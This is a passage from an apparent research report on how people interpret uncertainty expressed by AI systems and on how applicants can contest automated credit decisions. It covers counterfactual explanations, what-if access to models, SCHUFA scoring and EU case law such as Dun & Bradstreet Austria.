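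A second experiment varied the explanations' wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and length. Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain, so they did take in the hedges. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some participants saw only a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. If the same holds for letters, a lender's refusal could seem more certain when three paragraphs of detail surround "it is possible" than when the sentence is sent alone.

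The researchers then kept only the estimates whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong, but they were no more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most knew little about the subjects, and across the multiple-choice experiments participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps readers only if they know enough to correct it or can check it elsewhere.

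### What "very likely" is worth

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older psychological studies into a table of what 115 expressions mean to people, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. The value for "very likely" was 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o.

Duan and colleagues derived the second number by prompting GPT-4o to use such expressions while answering science questions, marking the answers, and searching for the values that best predicted which answers were right. The number is therefore neither a percentage that GPT-4o stated nor its internal probability, and a low value means that the expression tended to accompany wrong answers. "Likely" came out at exactly 0 and "absolutely certain" at exactly 1, which suggests that the values were rescaled and are more reliable as a ranking than as probabilities.

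Even the order of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence would mislead a reader, at least on these questions. People rate "very likely" at 0.853 and "I think" at 0.630, but GPT-4o's values were 0.355 and 0.710, so its "I think" answers deserved more trust. On a set of school mathematics problems, the meanings people give to GPT-4o's expressions were slightly worse than chance at predicting whether its answers were right.

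Readers respond to small changes of wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, some of the differences between similar phrases could be chance, though the difference between 4% and 96% is too large for that.

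Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. A refusal letter that mentions no doubt would then leave the same impression as one in which the lender insisted it was certain.

### Words, numbers and pictures

Steyvers and colleagues note that psychologists studied expressions such as "very unlikely" in climate policy, law, medicine and intelligence forecasting long before chatbots used them. According to research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, a word's meaning depends on what it describes. People read "possible" as more probable for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. They also read the same words as more probable for frequent events than for rare ones. A lender that uses "possible" in letters about a credit card and a mortgage could therefore convey different chances, even if its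 models were equally divided in both cases.

People tend to prefer expressing doubt in words but receiving it in numbers. Numbers are much less ambiguous than words, but a speaker who says "60%" has often rounded, while a listener may think the figure was calculated exactly. People who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it altogether. Løhre and Teigen, whom Ulmer and colleagues cite, found that grammar also matters, with "It is 60% certain" seeming more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging.

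A count may work better than a percentage. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which stating uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. On that evidence, the lender should write "42 of 100 equally accurate models would have approved your application", which also makes clear that the number is a count of models.

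*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of house valuation by Prabhudesai and colleagues. When participants saw the whole range of likely prices drawn as dots, they slowed down and thought more analytically. But Kim and colleagues also warn that even experts often misinterpret numbers and charts that express uncertainty.

Rollwagen and colleagues found the same problem in a hospital. They built a tool that forecasts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent, and tested it with twelve ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain, with a short note on how to read it. The version participants always saw last also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

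Participants easily found the days that needed more or fewer staff, scoring at least 0.94 out of 1 with every version. They scored between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked to find the days with the most or least uncertainty. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of where it was widest or narrowest, even after reading the note. A loan officer who saw a band from 0.51 to 0.65 around an applicant's score of 0.58 could make the same mistake and take 0.65 as the score.

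Of the participants' 44 comments about the displayed uncertainty or the note, 23 were negative, 16 neutral and five positive. One person asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested using it to plan spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Nine wanted to know why the tool had made a particular forecast or was unsure about it.

Rollwagen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people could read such bands without explanation, so the result may not apply to other users or charts. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks. The study had sixteen participants, so it is better evidence of how people misread a band than of how many do.

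### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A company might conclude from the nurses' comments that showing uncertainty only confuses people and makes them trust the system less. The hospital study partly supports this. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 with the plain forecast and 3.94 with the band. It rose to 4.44 when past forecasts were added, though participants had also had more practice by then. The band did not noticeably change how well they identified the days that needed action.

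Developers may also lose business if they train their chatbots to admit doubt. Many language models are trained with scores that predict which answers people will prefer. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which these scores were highest for plain statements and below zero for hedged ones. If the scores reflect what users like, admitting doubt may make a chatbot less popular.

Research on official figures and news suggests the opposite. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether people trust a number less when its uncertainty is stated. According to the *Paper Summary* by the research group AI Impacts, stating the uncertainty numerically lowered people's confidence in the number but not their trust in its source. Van der Bles has also argued, in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty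 about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, that people may react badly if they later feel misled by a figure presented as certain.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) describe a growing body of research with similar results, but caution that it was unclear how far this research applied to the COVID-19 pandemic. It is also unclear how far it applies to lenders. People may already trust a statistics office and accept its margins of error as good practice, but an applicant refused a loan may take a lender's stated uncertainty as an admission that the decision was careless.

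Kim and colleagues tested hedges in AI answers with 404 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine. Of these three, one saw answers without hedges, one saw some answers that began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"), and one saw some that began with an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but…").

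People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers and agreed with them less often than people who saw answers without hedges. They also got more questions right. An analysis not planned in advance suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that hedging with "I" works better than hedging with "it", since the real difference could be small.

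Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike, so participants could not use a hedge to tell whether a particular answer was wrong. The hedges must therefore have helped by making participants more cautious in general. Caution helps when a system makes many mistakes and the user can check its sources, as these participants could. The same hedges might do more harm than good if the system were more accurate or the user had no way to check.

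### When lower trust is a success

Whether a hedge has worked depends on which answers people stop accepting. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users accept 90% of unhedged answers, right or wrong. The developer could hedge every answer, which lowers acceptance to 70%. Or it could hedge only 25 answers, 15 of them wrong, and users might accept 30% of the hedged answers and still accept 90% of the rest.

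| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| A hedge on every answer | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Hedges on 25 answers, mostly wrong ones | 66 | 9 | 75 |

Hedging everything prevents four mistakes and loses 16 good answers, while selective hedging prevents nine mistakes and loses six good answers. A researcher who recorded only how much people trusted the chatbot would see two similar drops, from 90 to 70 and from 90 to 75. The difference appears only when someone marks the answers and counts the right and wrong ones separately, which satisfaction surveys and trust questionnaires do not do.

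Researchers also have to decide what a hedge means before they can call a reader's interpretation wrong, and their methods can hide how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences, five for each. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that reliable participants had given for that level of confidence, which left 12,762. Some of the discarded ratings were clearly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have come from attentive people who understood the sentence differently, and a chatbot that matched the remaining ratings would still mislead them.

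*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research by Jackson and colleagues, who found that language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A test that uses calm trivia questions could therefore overstate how much a worried user learns about the risk.

The lender can test whether readers take in the uncertainty stated in the loan refusal letter by showing it to people like the applicant, asking how many of the 100 models approved the loan, and counting how many people answer 42. Nobody can tell whether applicants' doubts about the refusal are justified, because nobody will find out whether this applicant would have repaid.

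## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A loan applicant may fully understand a refusal letter and still believe the lender made a mistake. To get the decision changed, they need evidence to put to the lender. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines what that evidence must contain and whether counterfactual explanations supply it.

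### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote separate three purposes that an explanation can serve. One is justification, which concerns whether the lender should be using its model at all. That depends on the model's record across all applicants and on whether its use is fair and legitimate. Few applicants could check this themselves, so experts have to test the model, and the developer and the lender have to show that it is reliable. A justified model that is right about 95% of applicants is still wrong about one in twenty, and its overall record can't be used to identify them.

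Recourse means telling a refused applicant what to change before applying again, on the assumption that the refusal was sound and that the lender is trying to help.

Contestability concerns the decision the lender has already made. Huang and Grote define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" broadly, to include a review, a correction or a second run of the procedure. The two sides are opponents here, because the applicant has to find a suspected error and the lender may prefer that nobody finds it. Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the system decides alone. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the score, because an officer can misuse a sound score or compensate for a flawed one.

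The evidence an applicant needs depends on what they are asking for. To start a review, they must show a serious possibility of error (the "triggering standard"), while to have the decision reversed, they must meet a higher "overturn standard". Huang and Grote base their definition on the triggering standard and leave what counts as "serious" to the law or practice in each field.

The sentence about 200 euros in the refusal letter gives the applicant recourse, because they can pay off a small loan and apply again. Even this may not work as expected, since a counterfactual usually ignores how one input affects another, a point Huang and Grote cite from Karimi and colleagues. Paying off the loan from savings, for example, might lower the applicant's score in another way.

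Telling an applicant that the lender would have approved them at 200 euros less gives them no ground for a challenge. The statement would be true whether the refusal was correct or the lender had the wrong repayment figure. An applicant who cited it would only be repeating the lender's reason for refusing.

### From an explanation to a challenge

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions as well as improve their chances next time. The usual argument is that an explanation shows people why the system reached its decision, so they can spot errors and use them to contest the decision.

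The first step requires a faithful explanation. Leonelli argues that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, produced by a separate system. A lender could then reply that the flaw lies in the explanation and leave the decision as it was. This objection applies less to counterfactuals, which the lender can check on the model itself. Leonelli proposes that experts set out the reasoning in advance as a network of stated probabilities, so that a person could dispute a particular link. The proposal is still only a design, and Leonelli leaves open how to translate reliably between a language model's text and the network.

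The third step requires somewhere to take the error. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

1. The applicant gets no reason for the refusal.
2. The applicant gets a reason but cannot check it.
3. The applicant has evidence but nobody to send it to.
4. The lender accepts appeals but has no published standard for deciding them.
5. The lender admits the error and corrects nothing.

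A better explanation helps with the first of these. The refusal letter already gets the applicant past it and leaves them at the second.

The second step, from knowing why to spotting errors, has some experimental support. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a study of parole decisions with 48 participants. Those who saw visual explanations that showed the AI's bias made significantly fairer decisions than those who had unexplained AI help or none. But the explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, and they made the system harder to use. The participants were also making the decisions, whereas a prisoner refused parole has only one case to look at and may not know what a biased explanation looks like.

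### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

Whether an applicant can spot an error also depends on the kind of error. Huang and Grote discuss three kinds but don't claim there are no others. The table splits the third, errors in data or computation, into two.

| What went wrong | Would a counterfactual expose it? | What would expose it more reliably |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a trait it should not have used | Only if it changes that trait, alone or with others | A search through all such traits and their combinations |
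| A generally sound pattern does not fit this person | Only if it mentions the pattern and the reader knows why it does not fit | Advice from someone who knows the field |
| The lender has a wrong or outdated figure | Only if it concerns that figure and states what value would have been enough | The applicant's record |
| The lender miscalculated something from correct figures | Only if it states what calculated value would have been enough | The calculated values next to the figures behind them |

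Huang and Grote illustrate discrimination with the case of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose rejection for service jobs led to a lawsuit over personality tests. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test, but this is not enough by itself. Behm also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point. Another candidate with the same counterfactual but no such reports might have had no case.

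A counterfactual about race can be enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, however large a change it counts as. They also note that the traits relevant to a challenge are mostly ones a person can't readily change, such as race, sex and age, while recourse requires traits that a person can change. One counterfactual therefore cannot be expected to support both a challenge and recourse.

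Naming the main cause doesn't solve this, because a minor cause can still be unlawful and decisive. Suppose another applicant also scored 0.58, after the model took off 0.10 for debt and 0.02 for being a woman. If the lender could give only one reason, it could honestly name debt, which counted five times as much. But she missed the threshold by exactly 0.02, so the lender would have approved a man with the same details. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's answer to explanation hacking is to give the explanation that best helps a person understand the decision. Huang and Grote reject that answer because of cases like this one.

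The number of counterfactuals to check grows quickly. A model might reject a black woman, and also reject her if either her race or her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Someone who tested the two traits separately would find nothing. If there are k traits that the lender may not use, and each has two possible values, the number of altered applications to test is

2ᵏ − 1.

That is 3 for two traits, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. If traits have more than two values, the number is the product of how many values each trait has, minus one. With two sexes, six ethnic groups and four marital statuses, it is 2 × 6 × 4 − 1 = 47.

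Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals take more work than they appear to. The growth in their number is a smaller problem for a computer than for a reader, though. A lender could run 1,023 altered applications automatically and report only those that would have succeeded. The applicant would then have to trust the lender to run them all. The search would also find nothing if the model never received the applicant's race and relied on a postcode that closely tracks it.

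Huang and Grote's second kind of error is a failure to generalise. In their example, a hospital model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. A counterfactual that mentions his diet would help him argue that he is one of the few people the model gets wrong, if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition. Even then, he might only get a review, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction could be right for a reason the model did not use.

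Data errors are the easiest to correct, but counterfactuals are a poor way to find them. Suppose the lender recorded monthly repayments of 650 euros, including 250 for a debt the applicant paid off last year, so the applicant actually pays 400. If the lender wrote that it would have approved the loan had repayments been 200 euros lower, the applicant couldn't spot the error, because the letter omits the recorded total. If the lender had written that it would have approved repayments of 450 euros or less, the applicant would have seen the mistake at once, because they already pay less than that. But if the lender had written about time in the job instead, the error would have stayed hidden either way.

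Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records, which they say guarantees that any input error will come to light. That claim is too strong, because people overlook things. The check also misses a wrong formula, a fault Huang and Grote mention themselves. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt is too high relative to her income. If the bank had both figures right but divided them wrongly, she would confirm the record and still be refused. She would also need to see the ratio to spot the mistake.

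### An error somewhere nearby

People do not read explanations without expectations. An applicant who learned that asking for a bigger loan would have raised their score would suspect a fault, and many researchers have hoped that this kind of suspicion could support a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues tested the idea mathematically by pairing three common expectations with three types of explanation:

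- Very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual can reveal a conflict with this rule.
- A change for the better, such as a higher income, should not lower the score. LIME can reveal a conflict, because it estimates whether each input pushed the score up or down.
- Certain facts should be enough to settle the matter. Anchors, a method that finds a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes among similar cases, can reveal a conflict with this rule.

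They then proved that even if the expectation is correct in the case at hand, which is a generous assumption, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. They rank the possible findings in four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | Meaning in the loan case | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Facts that the model did not consider |
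| Epistemic contestability | The refusal does not follow from the applicant's true details and the lender's own threshold | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about this applicant or a similar one | A counterfactual or Anchors, with a correct expectation |
| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's estimate is off for this applicant or a similar one, perhaps without affecting any decision | LIME, with a correct expectation |

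If the data are right, a finding at the second level implies one at the third, and a finding at the third implies one at the fourth, but not the other way round. The top level is not part of this chain, because a lender can assess all the available evidence correctly and still refuse someone who later wins the lottery and would have repaid.

One of Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexamples shows why a conflict between two decisions is not enough to show that a refusal was wrong. A lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model mistakenly doubles low chances. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets a score of 40%, and the lender refuses. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets 52%, and the lender approves. (The numbers here are changed slightly from the original so that no score falls exactly on the threshold.) The first applicant complains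 of inconsistent treatment. The complaint is justified, but the mistake was approving the second applicant, and the lender would refuse both if it corrected its model.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in a model they trained on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset. The model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although asking for a slightly larger loan is unlikely to make someone a better risk. The example shows that such conflicts can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers searched all the rejected applicants for the one closest to approval and deliberately let the model fit its training data too closely. The model was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

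The proof concerns prediction errors, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so it doesn't weaken Kenji's case, in which the counterfactual is itself the evidence of wrongdoing. The standard of proof also matters. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, and they consider a nearby error a very weak signal because most models have one. Under the triggering standard, a refusal that becomes an approval when the applicant asks for more money seems a good enough reason for someone to look at the file.

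### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own principles. The first is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement among equally good models. In this case, 42 of the lender's 100 models approved the applicant and 58 refused. Since nobody knows which group is right, this seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it.

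An applicant has a stronger case if the decision used wrong data. The applicant's job may have changed, a debt may appear twice, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the correct figures and the model approves the application with them, the refusal no longer follows from the lender's own rule. This argument assumes that the model is correct, which the lender can hardly deny while using it to refuse people. In the loan case, the lender would replace 650 euros with 400 and run the application again. It should do so even though the 250-euro difference is more than the 200 in the letter, because a model that favors an applicant for borrowing 38 more may not behave as expected.

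The remaining kind is "overruling evidence", which is facts the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The model has no input for the contract, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it raises their chance of repaying enough to change the decision. In practice this becomes a negotiation whose outcome depends on the reviewer as well as the evidence.

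Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of overruling evidence with a proof that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the lender uses each set of facts as well as possible. They count every mistake equally, in which case the result holds for a threshold of 0.50 but can fail for this lender's threshold of 0.60. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 0.61 chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 78 default. A new fact then divides them into 100 people with a chance of 0.55 and 100 with a chance of 0.67. The lender now makes 88 mistakes instead of 78, because it refuses the first group, 55 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 33 of whom default.

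The lender is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense if a bad loan costs one and a half times as much as a lost good one, and the weighted total then falls from 117 to 104.5. More evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but it doesn't necessarily help applicants, and any applicant who submits new facts risks weakening their own case.

### Letting people test the model

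An applicant who suspects one error can't do much with a counterfactual about something else. Several researchers would therefore let people choose their own counterfactuals. Huang and Grote propose letting a person submit a limited number of altered applications to the model. Behm could have tested whether he lost the job because of the personality test, and then whether he lost it because of his race, instead of being told that a doctorate would have helped. Freiesleben and colleagues call a similar arrangement "what-if access".

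Stewart's "counterfactual interrogation" is the most detailed version. A person has 30 days after a refusal to ask for access and then gets 50 queries. The organisation must run them on the version of the model that made the decision, and if it has not kept that version, the presumption favours the applicant. Each query returns a score, a range and a percentile rank. An applicant can appeal if a change that should not matter reverses the result or moves their rank by more than 15 percentile points. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination are also grounds for appeal, as are smaller shifts for people close to the threshold.

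Stewart illustrates this with an invented engineer, Maria, who is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. Updating the technologies on her CV raises the score to 0.69, which is less suspicious because an employer may have good reason to prefer newer skills. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should not matter and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal. The 15-point limit is provisional and rests partly on informal tests in which equivalent wording moved ranks by 2 to 5 points.

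*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a similar tool for recourse, an interface with a slider for each input, coloured to show how the score would change. Users look for the change they would find easiest to make. The sliders could also support a challenge if they included sex and age, which a designer thinking about recourse would probably leave out.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA has gone further and published a formula. It had already offered a free score simulator in 2022, according to The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022). Its new score, announced in March 2026, uses twelve criteria instead of about 100. The points for each criterion add up to a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA describes it as the first completely transparent credit score in the world and says that consumers and companies now see the same number. It also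 says that people will be able to calculate the score from their own data without statistical expertise.

This did not end the complaints. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected cases in which people's ratings had dropped although nothing in their finances had changed. One person called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". A published formula lets people check that their rating was added up correctly, but recalculating it can't show whether the twelve criteria are the right ones.

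In September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reported that SCHUFA was also working with scores that consumers could not see. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) traces this to research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found other models besides the public one, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the criticism, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which also reports that companies can get additional credit data on request. A mortgage applicant could therefore check all twelve criteria of the public score and still not know which score the bank had used.

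### Gaming, secrecy and the burden on the applicant

Lenders may object that people who can test a model will learn to manipulate it. Stewart replies that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a model with 10 to 50 inputs. Fair housing groups in the United States have also used matched pairs of testers since 1968 without the abuse critics feared.

The first reply works better for complicated models than for simple ones. If a score simply adds up points for twelve criteria, each with four levels, 37 queries would reveal every value, one for the starting point and three for each criterion. But gaming also requires an input that people can fake. A lender can verify repayments, and an applicant who pays off a debt to raise their score has done what the lender wanted. Huang and Grote worry instead that people who are already well off will be better at using what they learn,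 which would widen existing inequalities.

Organisations could cheat too, by recognising test queries and answering them more fairly than real applications, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators test without warning and penalise organisations that treat test queries differently from real applications.

Trade secrecy raises a similar difficulty. With enough queries, an outsider can reconstruct a model or infer private facts about the people in its training data. Protections against this depend on limiting queries, but every limit also lowers the applicant's chance of finding the error. Covering every combination of five two-valued traits takes 31 queries and covering six takes 63, so 50 queries would be enough for five traits but not six. Stewart also suggests a cap of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, so the 50 would take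 five months. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that access may expose proprietary information and be costly to provide. They answer that a right to contest means little without access, and that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

The hardest objection to answer is that contesting a decision puts a burden on the individual. Huang and Grote compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows the details of their own life but not which ones matter. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it affected the test. Huang and Grote propose case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes and could suggest what to ask. Stewart proposes automatically running a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for common kinds of discrimination and reporting the results in plain language, with publicly funded help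 for complicated cases. Stewart also concedes that trained testers, rather than people looking for a home, carry out fair housing tests, and that challenges to algorithms may work best the same way.

Stewart expects testing systems to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deployment, but this is an extrapolation from the cost of handling credit-report disputes and data requests. Huang and Grote discuss critics who would rather have independent bodies certify models as safe, as they do with medicines. Certification might catch more faults for less money, but the applicant would still have no way to correct a wrong repayment figure.

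### What an evaluator should check

An evaluator can measure contestability without waiting for real disputes by preparing a set of loan refusals and planting errors in some of them. The errors should include an outdated repayment record, a miscalculated ratio, a penalty for a forbidden trait and a penalty for two traits in combination. Participants would play the applicants, each with a sheet of true personal details and the same letter, records and access that the lender gives real applicants.

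The evaluator would then count how many of the planted errors participants found and could document, and how many sound refusals they challenged. The second count matters because a lender that encouraged everyone to appeal would look good on the first. The evaluator should report results separately for each kind of error, because an average would hide differences between them. For example, a lender that shows people their records might do very well at helping them find outdated repayments but give them no help in detecting discrimination.

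Some checks require access to the lender's systems. The evaluator should confirm that test queries go to the model version that made the decision, that the score people can test is the one the lender used, and that people can change forbidden traits in their queries as well as convenient ones. The evaluator should also submit a fact the model has no input for, such as a new job contract, and see whether it reaches someone with the authority to change the result.

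The lender should have to state in advance what evidence will start a review and what evidence will reverse a decision. The evaluator can then test each standard by submitting cases that fall just above and just below it. Better wording in the letter will not help an applicant who has proved that a repayment ended last year if the lender refuses to rerun the application.

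## Challenge and audit in law and in practice

Suppose the applicant has proved that the 250-euro repayment ended last year, and the lender still won't rerun the application. In the European Union, the main law for this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people get a copy of the personal data that an organisation is using about them, so the applicant could have learned that the lender had recorded repayments of 650 euros. Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

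Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people do have this right.

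### A refused phone contract

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given CK her score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". That statement would read the same whichever item had lowered her score, so she could not use it to find out which one had.

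In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court agreed with CK that the company had not told her enough to understand the score. The judgment became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had complied. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court. More than five years after the 2019 judgment, she was still arguing about what the company had to tell her.

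The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received contradicted the company's actual profiling. According to that information, including the score, her credit standing was very good, but the profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what she would need to check the company's account. The expert said she would need her personal data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, CK could have recalculated her own score and compared it with other people's.

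The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It could also be appropriate to give them a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

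A formula that is useless to a layperson as an explanation can still be the best evidence that an explanation is true. The expert wanted the formula for checking, and the court rejected it as a way of informing a layperson. If a company sent CK only two clear sentences, she would understand them but could not tell whether they were accurate.

The court ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This partly solves the problem of trade secrecy, because a judge or regulator can compare the explanation with the formula even if the applicant never sees the formula. A national law may not impose a general ban on access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

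The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so its ruling did not settle exactly what CK would receive. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling.

If the lender's decision was fully automated, the refusal letter probably falls short of this standard, because the applicant cannot tell from it which data the lender used. The sentence about 200 euros, however, is the kind of information the court recommends. The standard does not obviously require the lender to mention that 42 of 100 equally accurate models would have approved the loan.

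### Rules for credit decisions

A lender might avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The Court of Justice limited this workaround in a 2023 case about the credit bureau SCHUFA. As Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But a lender whose officers often depart from the score could still argue that Article 22 does not apply.

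The EU's Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, requiring only that the assessment involve automated processing of personal data. Article 18(8) gives consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret them.

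Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. High-risk systems include credit scoring. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. That may go slightly too far, because "to the extent" could leave Article 86 in force for anything the directive omits, such as how the lender's staff used the score.

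In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. Stewart objects that a consumer given this reason cannot check whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly or whether removing a disputed debt would change the decision. Consumers can dispute an entry in their credit file, which helps with an outdated debt but not with a miscalculated ratio. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circulars in 2025, which removed guidance on applying the law to algorithms but did not change the statutory duty to give reasons.

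### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that even a faithful technical explanation is the wrong thing to give a consumer. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge to set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired. Górski wants a bank to justify its decisions in the same way, using the facts of the application and the relevant legal and contractual rules.

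The comparison also covers scores a bank buys from someone else. A judge may rely on an expert witness but cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. In Górski's view, a bank likewise should not be able to write only that the credit bureau's score was too low.

Górski also cites rulings from before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in which the Amsterdam court of appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors. General weights can mislead an applicant. For example, income might carry half the weight in a model overall, even though credit history decided this applicant's case.

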